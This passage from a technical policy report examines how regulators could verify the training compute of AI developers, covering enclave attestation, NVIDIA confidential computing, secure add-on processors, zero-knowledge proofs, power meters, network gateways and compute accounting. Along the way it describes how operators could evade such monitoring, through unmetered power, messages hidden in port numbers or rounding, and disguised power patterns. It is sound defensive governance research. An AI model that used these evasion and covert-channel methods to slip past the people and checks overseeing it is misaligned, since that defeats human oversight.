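A developer can falsify its own FLOP count because it controls the program, the log and often the server. Secure hardware can limit that control. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area that the machine's administrator can't read or alter, and sign a statement identifying that program. If the program includes a counter that a regulator has approved, the regulator can tell if the developer replaces it with a false one.

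Engineers call the sealed-off area a trusted execution environment and the signed statement an attestation.

### How attestation works

VeriCount uses Intel's SGX, which protects a section of a program, called an enclave. According to *Twine* (2021), which presents a system for running software in SGX, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that never leave the chip. To detect changes from outside, it also keeps hashes of the contents, which are short codes calculated from the data that change if the data changes even slightly.

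A counter in a training program could use attestation as follows:

1. An auditor reviews the counter's source code, approves it and records its hash.
2. When the developer starts the program, the processor itself calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
3. The verifier, who may be the auditor or a regulator, sends a new random number as a challenge.
4. The hardware signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
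5. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the hash. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old statement, and the hash must match the approved version.
6. The program creates its own signing key in protected memory and includes the public half in the attestation. It then signs each log entry, so the verifier can trace every count to the approved program.

An ordinary signed log shows only that nobody changed the entries afterwards. With attestation, the signature also covers the code that produced them.

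Any edit to the program changes its hash, and developers edit their training code often. An auditor who had to approve the whole program would need to review every new version, including code the developer considers a trade secret.

### Metering code inside an enclave

*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem for ordinary cloud software. It is designed to produce a usage log that both the customer and the cloud provider can trust, without either having to approve the other's software. It uses two small enclaves whose code is public. The first takes the customer's program, adds counting instructions and signs the result. The second checks that signature, runs the program and writes the log. Both companies can audit the enclaves and verify them by attestation, while the customer's code stays private.

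The customer converts the program to WebAssembly, a portable format designed for running untrusted code safely. The first enclave divides the program into blocks that always run from beginning to end. After each block, it adds an instruction that increases a counter by the number of instructions in the block, with more weight for slow operations such as division. WebAssembly programs must declare which global variables they change, so the enclave can keep the counter in a variable that the customer's code never changes.

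Goltzsche and colleagues tested the system on volunteer computing, short cloud jobs and web pages. The accounting slowed programs by at most 10%.

Like FlopCounterMode, this method gives the same count for the same task on any machine, however long the task takes. Goltzsche and colleagues avoided measuring time because the operator of an SGX machine can delay the enclave's requests to the clock, which makes a job appear longer. That delay could distort a speed in FLOP/s, but not a FLOP total, which doesn't need a clock.

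Measuring time in an enclave is still possible with some extra machinery. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) describes meters for compute time and memory use in SGX, intended for cloud jobs that providers have to measure to within a fraction of a second. The meters add less than 6.3% to running time in standard benchmarks.

These overheads are low enough for a training run, but neither system measures AI chips. AccTEE counts only the instructions inside the WebAssembly program. In AI training, that program would mostly send requests to the chips, so AccTEE would miss nearly all the FLOP.

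Memory is another obstacle. The SGX machines that Goltzsche and colleagues describe have only 93 megabytes of usable protected memory. The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier sections take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which largely removes this limit.

A meter for AI training could still separate public metering code from a private workload, as AccTEE does. The meter would have to intercept every request to the AI chips and block the training program from accessing the meter's memory. FlopCounterMode intercepts standard operations but doesn't protect its memory from the training program, so attesting the counter alone wouldn't prevent the developer's code from overwriting the count.

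### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. The verifier must check separately that the program counts correctly. If the approved counter has no formula for 8-bit matrix multiplication, then even with valid signatures on every log entry, it will miss most of the compute in an 8-bit training run.

Custom kernels make this harder. The meter could block any kernel without an approved formula, which would prevent undercounting but delay developers who had written a faster kernel. If it instead ran unknown kernels and listed them as uncounted, the total would be incomplete.

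SGX's attestation uses a hash of an enclave's contents taken when the processor creates the enclave. Training programs often load or compile more code as they run, and the original hash covers that code only if the approved program checks it before use.

Attestation also provides no information about other machines. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens using attested chips, then trains it on another 15 trillion using chips without a meter. The log correctly records 6.3 × 10^24 model FLOP, half the true total of 1.26 × 10^25.

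The meter could make this omission easier to detect by signing a hash of the model's parameters at the start and end of each session. A regulator could then check whether the first session started from random parameters and the last one produced the finished model. The hashes would also link the sessions before and after a crash, but they wouldn't reveal compute used to generate private synthetic data.

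### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. It is commercially available now, but NVIDIA designed it for privacy rather than metering. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a study by outside researchers, describes the switch to confidential mode as seamless for users.

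*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works. The server needs an Intel or AMD processor that can protect a whole virtual machine. The AI chip proves its identity with a key built into the silicon and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver inside the virtual machine then sets up an encrypted connection to the chip, and the customer's programs can start after attestation.

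This check is meant to protect the customer, who can skip it. According to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, the driver rejects work until either the attestation software or the user marks the chip as ready. A program can therefore run in confidential mode without anyone having checked the chip, so a regulator would need to see an attestation result.

The protection also guards against the wrong party for a regulator's purposes. NVIDIA intends it to stop whoever runs the host from reading or changing the customer's code and data. That would prevent a cloud provider from altering the count, but the developer has the motive to lower it and normally administers the inside of the virtual machine. The regulator would have to approve the machine's system software as well as the counter, and make sure the developer couldn't use administrative rights to replace either. Monfared and colleagues likewise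 warn that confidential mode doesn't guarantee resource accounting.

Full confidential mode turns off the chip's performance counters, so neither the customer nor the provider can use them. NVIDIA also lets a server's management controller read only basic information about the chip's health. A counter that works from matrix sizes can still run because it doesn't need any of these readings.

NVIDIA offers a developer mode in which encryption stays on and the performance counters work. According to ACM Queue, the attestation report shows when this mode is active, and the chip then fails attestation under NVIDIA's own rules. A regulator could in principle write rules that accept a chip in this mode, but developers might reasonably object to exposing the counter readings.

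Confidential mode can make the inside count harder to falsify, but it removes the activity readings that a provider could compare with that count.

Secure hardware is also awkward to use for a large training run. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe virtual machines with up to eight AI chips each, so a run on 8,000 chips would need at least 1,000 virtual machines. The verifier would have to check every attestation, confirm that all the logs came from the same run, and add them up. On Hopper, the eight-chip mode also leaves traffic between chips in a server unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it.

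NVIDIA reports minimal slowdown from confidential mode on its Blackwell Ultra chips, but its benchmark tested inference. Training moves much more data between servers, so the result may not apply to it.

Attackers with physical access have broken trusted execution environments, and NVIDIA's guarantees exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. A customer renting chips in someone else's building would find a physical attack difficult. The denial-of-service exclusion matters less for metering, because an operator that cuts the power also stops the training and leaves a gap in the log.

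### How the alternatives compare

Other approaches rely less on the chip's manufacturer, but none of them is ready to use:

| Approach | Status | What the verifier has to trust | Would it give a FLOP total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's confidential computing | Deployed, for privacy | The makers of the AI chip and the main processor | Only with an approved counter added |
| Metering in an SGX enclave | Prototyped for ordinary processors | Intel's hardware and the public metering code | No, it measures instructions or time |
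| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed | An added processor and its tamper-resistant enclosure | Yes |
| Timing and memory probes | Prototyped | The verifier's own challenges and clock | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Proposed | The proof software and a device on the network | Yes, for a declared run |

### Adding a secure processor

*Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the equipment from physical tampering. The design, called FlexHEG, would be open source so that governments that don't trust NVIDIA or one another could inspect it.

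How strong the enclosure needs to be depends on its purpose. To verify past training, the enclosure only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find. If the system also has to guarantee that a developer won't exceed a limit in the future, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in.

In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could replace the chip's network card. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's inner workings. The guarantee processors could also identify one another and coordinate, which would help add up counts across thousands of chips. FLOP counting for a large training run is one of the uses Petrie and Aarne develop in detail.

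They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, which looks very unlikely for a version built into new chips. They estimate that the design changes would take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

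Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the chip it monitors. It could also conflict with confidential computing, which currently blocks other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne think NVIDIA may have to change this anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

As a rough guide, they consider a cost increase of 1% to 2% acceptable in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulation requires it. A prototype device measures a chip's power use from outside, but the full system is still a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting against physical tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, is an open research problem.

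### Timing and memory probes

Monfared and colleagues' timed tests require neither a trusted chip nor a trusted server. Besides the matrix puzzles and memory test described earlier, they include a search for a number whose hash meets a condition, similar to Bitcoin mining. They also include a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so adding processor cores doesn't speed up any single chain.

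Matrix puzzles slow down when another program uses the tensor cores, while the chained calculations compete for the chip's general-purpose cores. The matrix puzzles are therefore the more relevant test for AI training, but their solution times vary randomly, so the verifier needs many results before drawing a conclusion.

The researchers built and tested prototypes on an H100 and a T4, a smaller and older data-centre chip. The chips were otherwise running language model inference, so the experiments don't show how the tests would affect a large training run.

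All the puzzles also use power continuously. The memory test runs at random moments, about once a minute on average in the experiments, so it has little effect on speed. But it leaves only 20 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free for training.

A verifier also needs to know which chip produced an answer. Monfared and colleagues use small differences in rounding to identify the chip's model, which can reveal that a different type did the work. The method can't distinguish one H100 from another, so in a data centre with thousands of them, a correct and prompt answer would show that some H100 was available, but not that it was the one the verifier meant to test.

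### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, which for AI training would include the model's parameters and training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that proving a training run this way would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving a 23-day run on the same machines would take roughly 31,000 years.

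In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed checking random samples instead of proving every operation. The procedure has three stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the dataset, the starting parameters and a description of a training step. The contents stay private.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer at every step. A separate device records hashes of the data travelling between servers.
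3. Once these records are fixed, an auditor selects steps and individual results at random. The developer repeats the selected work and produces a proof that the results follow from the committed inputs.

The auditor would normally check 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from each matrix multiplication. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20. If only 0.1% were wrong, the chance would be about 1%.

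The proof would also contain a running FLOP total. At each step, it would add the FLOP implied by the training description and check that the total was below a limit the developer had declared. If the developer that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens had declared its reported 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP as the limit, it could not have produced a valid proof after about step 1.47 million, with some 400,000 steps left.

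Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that the training run's overhead is below 10%, although their table gives about 2% to 10%. Most of the overhead comes from making the calculations repeatable. AI chips normally add numbers in whichever order is fastest, and rounding then causes slight differences between runs. The developer would have to use the same order each time so that a repeated step gave identical results.

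The overhead estimate is for a model with 405 billion parameters, but its figure for the overhead of repeatability comes from tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The estimate also assumes a simple way of dividing the work among chips. Developers of very large models often split individual layers across several chips too, and the existing settings that make this repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose new software to fix this, but they haven't built it.

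The researchers estimate that a complete proof of one training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. They expect verification to use less than 1% of the training budget. In a run of ten million chip-hours, 1% would be enough to prove about 13 complete steps, so most checks would have to cover smaller pieces of work.

The researchers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a language model with at least a million parameters, using the same floating-point arithmetic as the chips. Nobody has done this, and the researchers say they would have to redesign the system if it is impossible.

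Hardware faults are another problem. A run of ten million chip-hours might contain 100 to 1,000 silent errors, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them. The researchers also need a network device that can hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and a reliable way to match the data it records to the numbers in the training program.

Even if its problems were solved, the basic design would cover only the initial training of dense models in a single data centre. It leaves sparse models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres for later extensions. Many of the largest recent models are sparse, and reinforcement learning counts toward both the European and Californian thresholds, so the first version would often omit some of the compute that the law covers.

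The system would still need some trusted hardware, because without the network device, a developer could invent a consistent record of calculations that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prefer a device that the auditor owns and installs. Until one is available, they suggest using a network card that attests to its own software, but the verifier would then have to trust the card's manufacturer.

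## What can be measured when the developer owns the data centre?

A cloud bill is good evidence of compute because the provider and the customer have reasons to check each other's figures. A developer that owns its data centre has no such bill. It may charge its research department for chips that another department runs, but that charge is weaker evidence because the same company keeps the records for both sides.

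If the developer owned the 8,000 H100s in the earlier examples, it would supply all three of the allocation records, the chip readings and the count from the training program, so they could match exactly and still be false.

### Ownership and the incentive to collude

In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that many leading developers either ran their own data centres or had close ties to a company that did. Google built data centres for its own AI products, and Meta mostly kept its computing power for internal use. OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had ties to both Amazon and Google. That January, the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into such partnerships, though it was concerned with competition, not compute reporting.

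A developer can combine these arrangements or change them between models. A regulator would therefore need to know who ran the machines for each training run. Heim and colleagues want any duties on providers to cover in-house computing, so that a company can't avoid those duties by claiming it has no customers.

A close partnership between a developer and a cloud provider may pose a problem similar to common ownership, because both partners profit when AI development speeds up. This argument is based on incentives, not on a known case of false reporting. The risk is probably lower with a partner than within a single company, where a manager can order a subordinate to change a record. A separate provider would have to risk penalties and its reputation with other customers for a benefit that goes largely to the developer.

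### Inspectors and whistleblowers

For in-house computing, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections by the regulator. Spot checks could compare the chips on site with a register of chip sales. This would give the regulator an upper limit on the whole site's compute, but counting the chips wouldn't show how they had been used before the inspection.

Heim and colleagues also propose a whistleblower scheme, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how one might work. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, some of whom may know facts that contradict the company's report without realising anything is wrong. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Its awards are 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, so the tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines.

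An employee may fear that the company monitors its computers and offices. The working paper therefore suggests meetings in a building that the inspecting side has secured. The company would have to send relevant staff there regularly, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The working paper describes such schemes as ready to use but of uncertain effectiveness, which depends largely on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The schemes may work relatively well for exposing a false compute total, since it would be hard to hide from the company's engineers.

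In the longer term, Heim and colleagues want rules modelled on bank supervision to keep compute providers sufficiently independent of the developers they serve. A provider that broke these rules could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. Antitrust law could also restrict the closest partnerships. Within a single company, a separate metering department would make a false report harder to arrange because more people would have to take part. However, they would all have the same employer.

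### Meters outside the chips

Without a cloud bill, a regulator could take its own readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting an electricity meter on each server's power supply to record how long the server was active. If the 8,000 H100s were in 1,000 eight-chip servers, all active for 30 days, the readings would add up to 5.76 million chip-hours. The compute ceiling would be 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, the same as a cloud provider would calculate from its billing records. An inspector would still have to confirm which chips were in the servers.

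The regulator could cover an entire building with a few standard meters, but their readings would include the power used by the cooling system and the ordinary processors. Measuring each AI chip separately would avoid this, but this cluster would need 8,000 sensors, and the operator might have to alter its servers to fit one between each chip and its power supply.

The tests described earlier showed that estimating FLOP from power is much less reliable than counting chip-hours. According to the working paper, a verifier might get only a "menu of options", with one total if the chips were training and another if they were running a finished model. Sensors for temperature or electromagnetic emissions could narrow the choice, but researchers still have to establish which measurements would help.

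An operator could evade the meters by powering some of the servers through a hidden cable or from an unmetered generator. Inspectors would need to look for both, and could check whether the cooling equipment and the heat leaving the building fit the recorded power. The meters would also have to take readings very often or at random times, so that the operator couldn't slow the chips down just before each reading.

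To protect confidentiality, the working paper adapts practices from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The meters would have no outside connection, and inspectors would read their logs on site with the owner's staff watching. The owner could examine a random sample of the meters for hidden functions. Tamper-evident packaging would let inspectors see whether anyone had opened the rest.

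### A design for parties that don't trust each other

Power meters reveal little about what the chips calculated. Recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster could reveal much more, but that data includes trade secrets and customers' messages.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to record it without handing it over. The 2026 working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It concerns a treaty between rival states, and assumes that the data centre's operator wants to break the rules in secret, that the verifier wants to steal the operator's models, and that neither trusts a chip supplied by the other.

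The main procedure has five steps:

1. A network tap copies all traffic on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside world.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it.
3. An optical splitter, a simple glass component that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to make sure that nothing else has leaked.
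4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching traffic into an isolated auditing environment inside its own data centre.
5. At least three independently sourced computers repeat the recorded work there. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have one that they trust. A short verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Checking a sample of records can be enough, because finding one false record exposes an operator that is trying to cheat in secret. The statistics are the same as for the sampled proofs in the previous section. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks give the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same chance takes about 3,000 checks if only 0.1% are false. These numbers don't depend on the cluster's size.

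The parts of the design differ in how close they are to use:

| Part | What it observes or does | What each side has to trust | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Hash all traffic in and out | The verifier trusts its tap, and the operator checks the output | Commercial taps, but not this cross-checked version |
| Memory challenges (optional) | Test whether certain data is in a server's memory | The verifier's own clock | Early experiments |
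| Auditing environment | Repeats and judges sampled work | Each side trusts its own computer | Simpler systems for nuclear warhead inspections |
| Exact replay | Tests whether declared work gives the recorded output | Each side's own checking equipment | A slow emulator, shown on a 4-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (alternative) | Confirm sampled work without revealing the data | The proof method and its software | Proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters |
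| Defences against hidden signals | Block or jam radio and power-line signals | Inspectors and the equipment they check | Costly products for secret facilities, none for mass use |

Network taps are the most mature part. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. Cankaya's version would also need minimal hashing circuits and a device to remove messages hidden in the traffic. Researchers have built such a device from a reprogrammed network switch, but nobody has built one with fixed circuits, which would be harder to attack.

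Like the memory test described earlier, memory challenges rely on timing. A server can read its own main memory in about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from another server takes 10 to 20 times as long. The verifier could also fill a group of servers with random data to erase anything hidden there, which would take tens of minutes for the main memory and hours for the drives. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

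The auditing environment has to be both fast and secure, so Cankaya divides the work between two machines. An ordinary AI chip, which nobody needs to trust, repeats the calculation. A much simpler trusted device gives the chip the inputs and compares its output with the operator's claimed result. The device withholds the claimed result from the chip so that a compromised chip can't just copy it.

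The operator would have to record the chip model, the exact parameters, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch sizes. Without these records, rounding differences could make honestly reported work look falsely reported.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the auditing environment if they improve. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya calculates from this that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's requests broke the rules. The calculation covers only inference, and the proofs don't reproduce the rounding of real AI chips.

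### How much the design would reveal about training compute

Cankaya considers a model's total training FLOP too coarse a measure for a treaty that might also restrict what people use AI for. The design is therefore meant to identify every pass through a model. An AI law with a compute threshold requires only the total training FLOP, but the design doesn't supply that figure directly.

For inference, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips. A training run spreads one model over thousands, so the verifier must either monitor the boundary of the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it. Taps at the boundary would record training data going in and saved models coming out, but not the training steps in between. A developer that trained on the same data twice might need to load it only once, so the taps could miss the second pass.

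Replaying sampled steps, like repeating a few steps with a clean counter, might not reveal missing steps. Random sampling works best when there are many false records. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model declared 937,500 steps and hid another 937,500 between two of them, every declared step except one would replay correctly. A random check of 3,000 steps would have only a 0.3% chance of including the false one. Comparing saved copies of the model from before and after each step might expose the jump, as might a power record showing weeks of undeclared activity.

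### The June 2026 gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the traffic recorder in more detail. The recorder, called a "Secure Gateway Device", would sit between the point where a data centre decrypts incoming traffic and its internal network. It would hash the traffic's contents and remove places where the operator could hide a message.

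For example, software can choose the port number of each connection fairly freely. A client making 1,000 requests per second could send about 10 megabytes a day by picking port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1. The gateway would replace such numbers with random ones. Both sides would contribute to each random number and commit to their part before seeing the other's, so neither could control the result. The gateway would also release data on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between packets can carry a message too.

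The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because each side can observe the other's components through optical splitters. However, both sides have to trust that data can leave the building only through the gateway.

The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Replay has to allow for small rounding differences, which an operator could use to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A fleet of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the 140 gigabytes of parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model in under eight hours. This is a worst case, with every chip busy and the operator in control of all the answers. Making inference exactly repeatable could nearly close the leak.

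Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to stop an operator from secretly moving the results of undeclared work out of the data centre. A developer that understates its training compute doesn't need to move anything out secretly, because it can release the finished model openly and lie only about how long it trained. The outgoing traffic would look normal.

### Cost, secrecy and readiness

Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, because nobody has priced the complete system. At $30,000 per H100, 8,000 chips cost $240 million, so the system would have to cost less than $24 million, and ideally $2.4 million.

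Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost of storing a year of traffic. In their example, 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens per second, and each token travels in a message of about 200 bytes. A year of this traffic fills 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the researchers put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate leaves out the servers and electricity needed to run the drives, but it also assumes very wasteful storage with no compression, so real traffic might take up far less space.

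Hashing alone doesn't keep the traffic secret. If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing longer stretches of traffic together. The auditing environment is a greater risk, because computers that the verifier controls would work directly on the operator's models and customer data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter there. A verifier's computer could send one bit by returning a deliberately wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

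All of these designs also depend on who controls the installation. Cankaya would have guards or cameras continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the tap cables, who enters, and what equipment they touch. Inspectors would remove random samples of the optical parts for laboratory tests. A regulator supervising a company in its own country could probably drop some of these precautions, because it can compel testimony and impose fines, and may not need to assume that the chip maker is helping the company cheat. It would still need to protect the company's secrets and prevent staff from bypassing the meters.

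Neither traffic-recording paper reports a test on a working AI cluster. The evidence comes from individual parts, such as the stock exchange's taps and the proofs made on a single chip. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They think a first demonstration could use one inference server, one gateway and one server to check the results, and would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave the physical security of the building to others.

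## How can the two measurements be checked against each other?

An outside measurement covers everything the chips did but not what the work was for. A count inside the training program covers a single job and depends on the developer's honesty. Compute accounting subtracts one from the other:

unexplained compute = total measured from outside − compute used by declared jobs

The developer lists its jobs and how much compute each one used. If the list accounts for nearly all of the cloud provider's total, too little is left over for a large undeclared run. A developer that understates a training run to stay below a threshold makes the unexplained part larger. To shrink it, the developer has to overstate the compute used by another job, such as answering users' questions. The regulator therefore has to test the declared jobs as well as add up their compute.

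*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that it is hard to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. One difficulty is that the two figures are usually in different units, since the provider has chip-hours or hardware FLOP and the developer has model FLOP.

### Converting the figures

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to compare the two measurements, each based on a different assumption about how the developer used the chips.

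The regulator can convert the declared model FLOP into chip-hours by assuming that the developer trained efficiently:

explained chip-hours = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

The 8,000 H100s from the earlier examples were active for 30 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours. The developer declares the 70-billion-parameter run of 6.3 × 10^24 model FLOP. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the run accounts for 3.54 million chip-hours and leaves 2.22 million (39%) unexplained, but at 31% it accounts for the whole month.

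The working paper recommends assuming a high utilisation. Otherwise, a developer that trained more efficiently than the regulator expected could use the time it saved for an undeclared run. With this assumption, however, honest developers with slow software can't account for all their hours. The regulator could base its assumption on the utilisation that similar runs have achieved, or even help the developer speed up its training.

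The regulator can also estimate hardware FLOP from readings such as power draw and compare the estimate with the declared model FLOP multiplied by an allowed ratio of hardware to model FLOP. Suppose the chips performed 8.4 × 10^24 hardware FLOP because the developer used full recomputation. An allowed ratio of 4/3 accounts for all of it. A ratio of 1, the strictest assumption, leaves 2.1 × 10^24 unexplained even though the developer has hidden nothing. The regulator could set a maximum ratio in advance, but banning recomputation would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no recomputation, so it avoids this problem.

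A regulator shouldn't combine the strictest versions of these two methods for the same training run, because their assumptions can conflict. One assumes the most efficient training possible and the other assumes no recomputation, but efficient training often involves some recomputation.

In the remaining method, the regulator counts the active chip-hours and accepts only those in which the power draw or network traffic has the pattern the declared job should produce. The regulator can learn this pattern by running the job on similar hardware, and needs no figure for utilisation or recomputation. The main worry is that a developer could run the job in fewer hours while keeping its pattern.

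### Tests of pattern matching

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach with a sensor around a chip's power cable. A statistical model learned the current patterns of idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

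It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a cluster of 8,000 chips would produce about 900 false alarms an hour, so a regulator would need some way to combine the alarms before acting on them.

The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves out idle time, the monitor raises the alarm almost constantly when the chips are idle, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work.

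Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for signs of training in a whole facility's power draw. Training repeats the same step, which gives the power draw a regular rhythm. In simulations with a meter that took two readings per second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise was varying the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

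Both studies tried to detect training on chips that were supposed to be doing something else. If the developer said its run took 23 days and the chips then sat idle for a week, this kind of monitor could check whether the chips were really idle that week. It would be much less useful for finding an undeclared training run alongside a declared one.

### Working through the example

The 8,000 chips could have performed at most 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer declares 6.3 × 10^24 model FLOP with full recomputation, or 8.4 × 10^24 hardware FLOP. This implies a hardware utilisation of 41%, which is ordinary.

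Subtracting the declared run from the ceiling leaves 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold. But this assumes the chips could have run at full speed all month. If they could have averaged at most 50% of full speed, only 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP is left. That is less than a fifth of the threshold, so an undeclared run on these chips alone could not have crossed it.

Suppose the provider reads the chips' activity counters and estimates that they actually performed 1.03 × 10^25 hardware FLOP. The developer then has to explain the extra 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It might have come from evaluations or from steps repeated after a crash, or the training run might have been longer than the developer declared.

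If all the work belonged to one run, that run is above the European threshold without recomputation but below it with full recomputation. Repeating about 8% of the forward pass would have been enough to bring it below. The provider can't tell from its FLOP estimate how much of the forward pass the program repeated, so determining whether the run exceeds the threshold depends on a setting in the developer's own code and records.

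A measurement error of 10% in either direction gives the following range:

| Hardware FLOP | Model FLOP with full recomputation | Model FLOP without recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| 1.03 × 10^25 (the estimate) | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 1.13 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 1.13 × 10^25 |

If the regulator can confirm that the developer used full recomputation, the measurement error doesn't matter, because the run is below the threshold in every row. If the developer used no recomputation, the measurement isn't accurate enough to show whether the run exceeded the threshold.

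The same error has a larger effect on the unexplained compute. A 10% error in the total is about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the unexplained 1.9 × 10^24 could be from 0.8 to 2.9 × 10^24.

At a big company, a small percentage of unexplained compute can be enough for a very large training run. In a year, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. A tenth of that would be enough for one run above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or twelve at the European threshold of 10^25. To rule out a single hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to account for more than 99% of its compute. The power-based estimates described earlier had typical errors of 4.5% to 10%, which is far too coarse. The regulator would do better to divide the total by cluster and by month, and look for any period with enough unexplained compute for such a run.

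### Testing whether the declared work took place

A regulator could check a declared run by repeating all of it, but this would cost as much as the original. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests repeating samples instead. The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the training settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and snapshots of the model saved along the way. The check then has four steps:

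1. The developer gives the regulator hashes of the transcript, so that it can't change the contents later.
2. The regulator chooses pairs of neighbouring snapshots.
3. Starting from the earlier snapshot in each pair, a computer that both sides trust repeats the training up to the later one.
4. The regulator accepts the segment if the result is close enough to the later snapshot.

Recomputation doesn't change the result of a training step, so the regulator can't tell from the re-run whether the developer used it. But once the regulator has confirmed the steps, it can calculate the declared run's model FLOP directly. It then needs to know about recomputation only to determine how much other work the chips could have done. If the outside estimate is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the regulator has confirmed the declared 6.3 × 10^24, the unexplained compute is 1.9 × 10^24 with full recomputation and 4.0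 × 10^24 with none.

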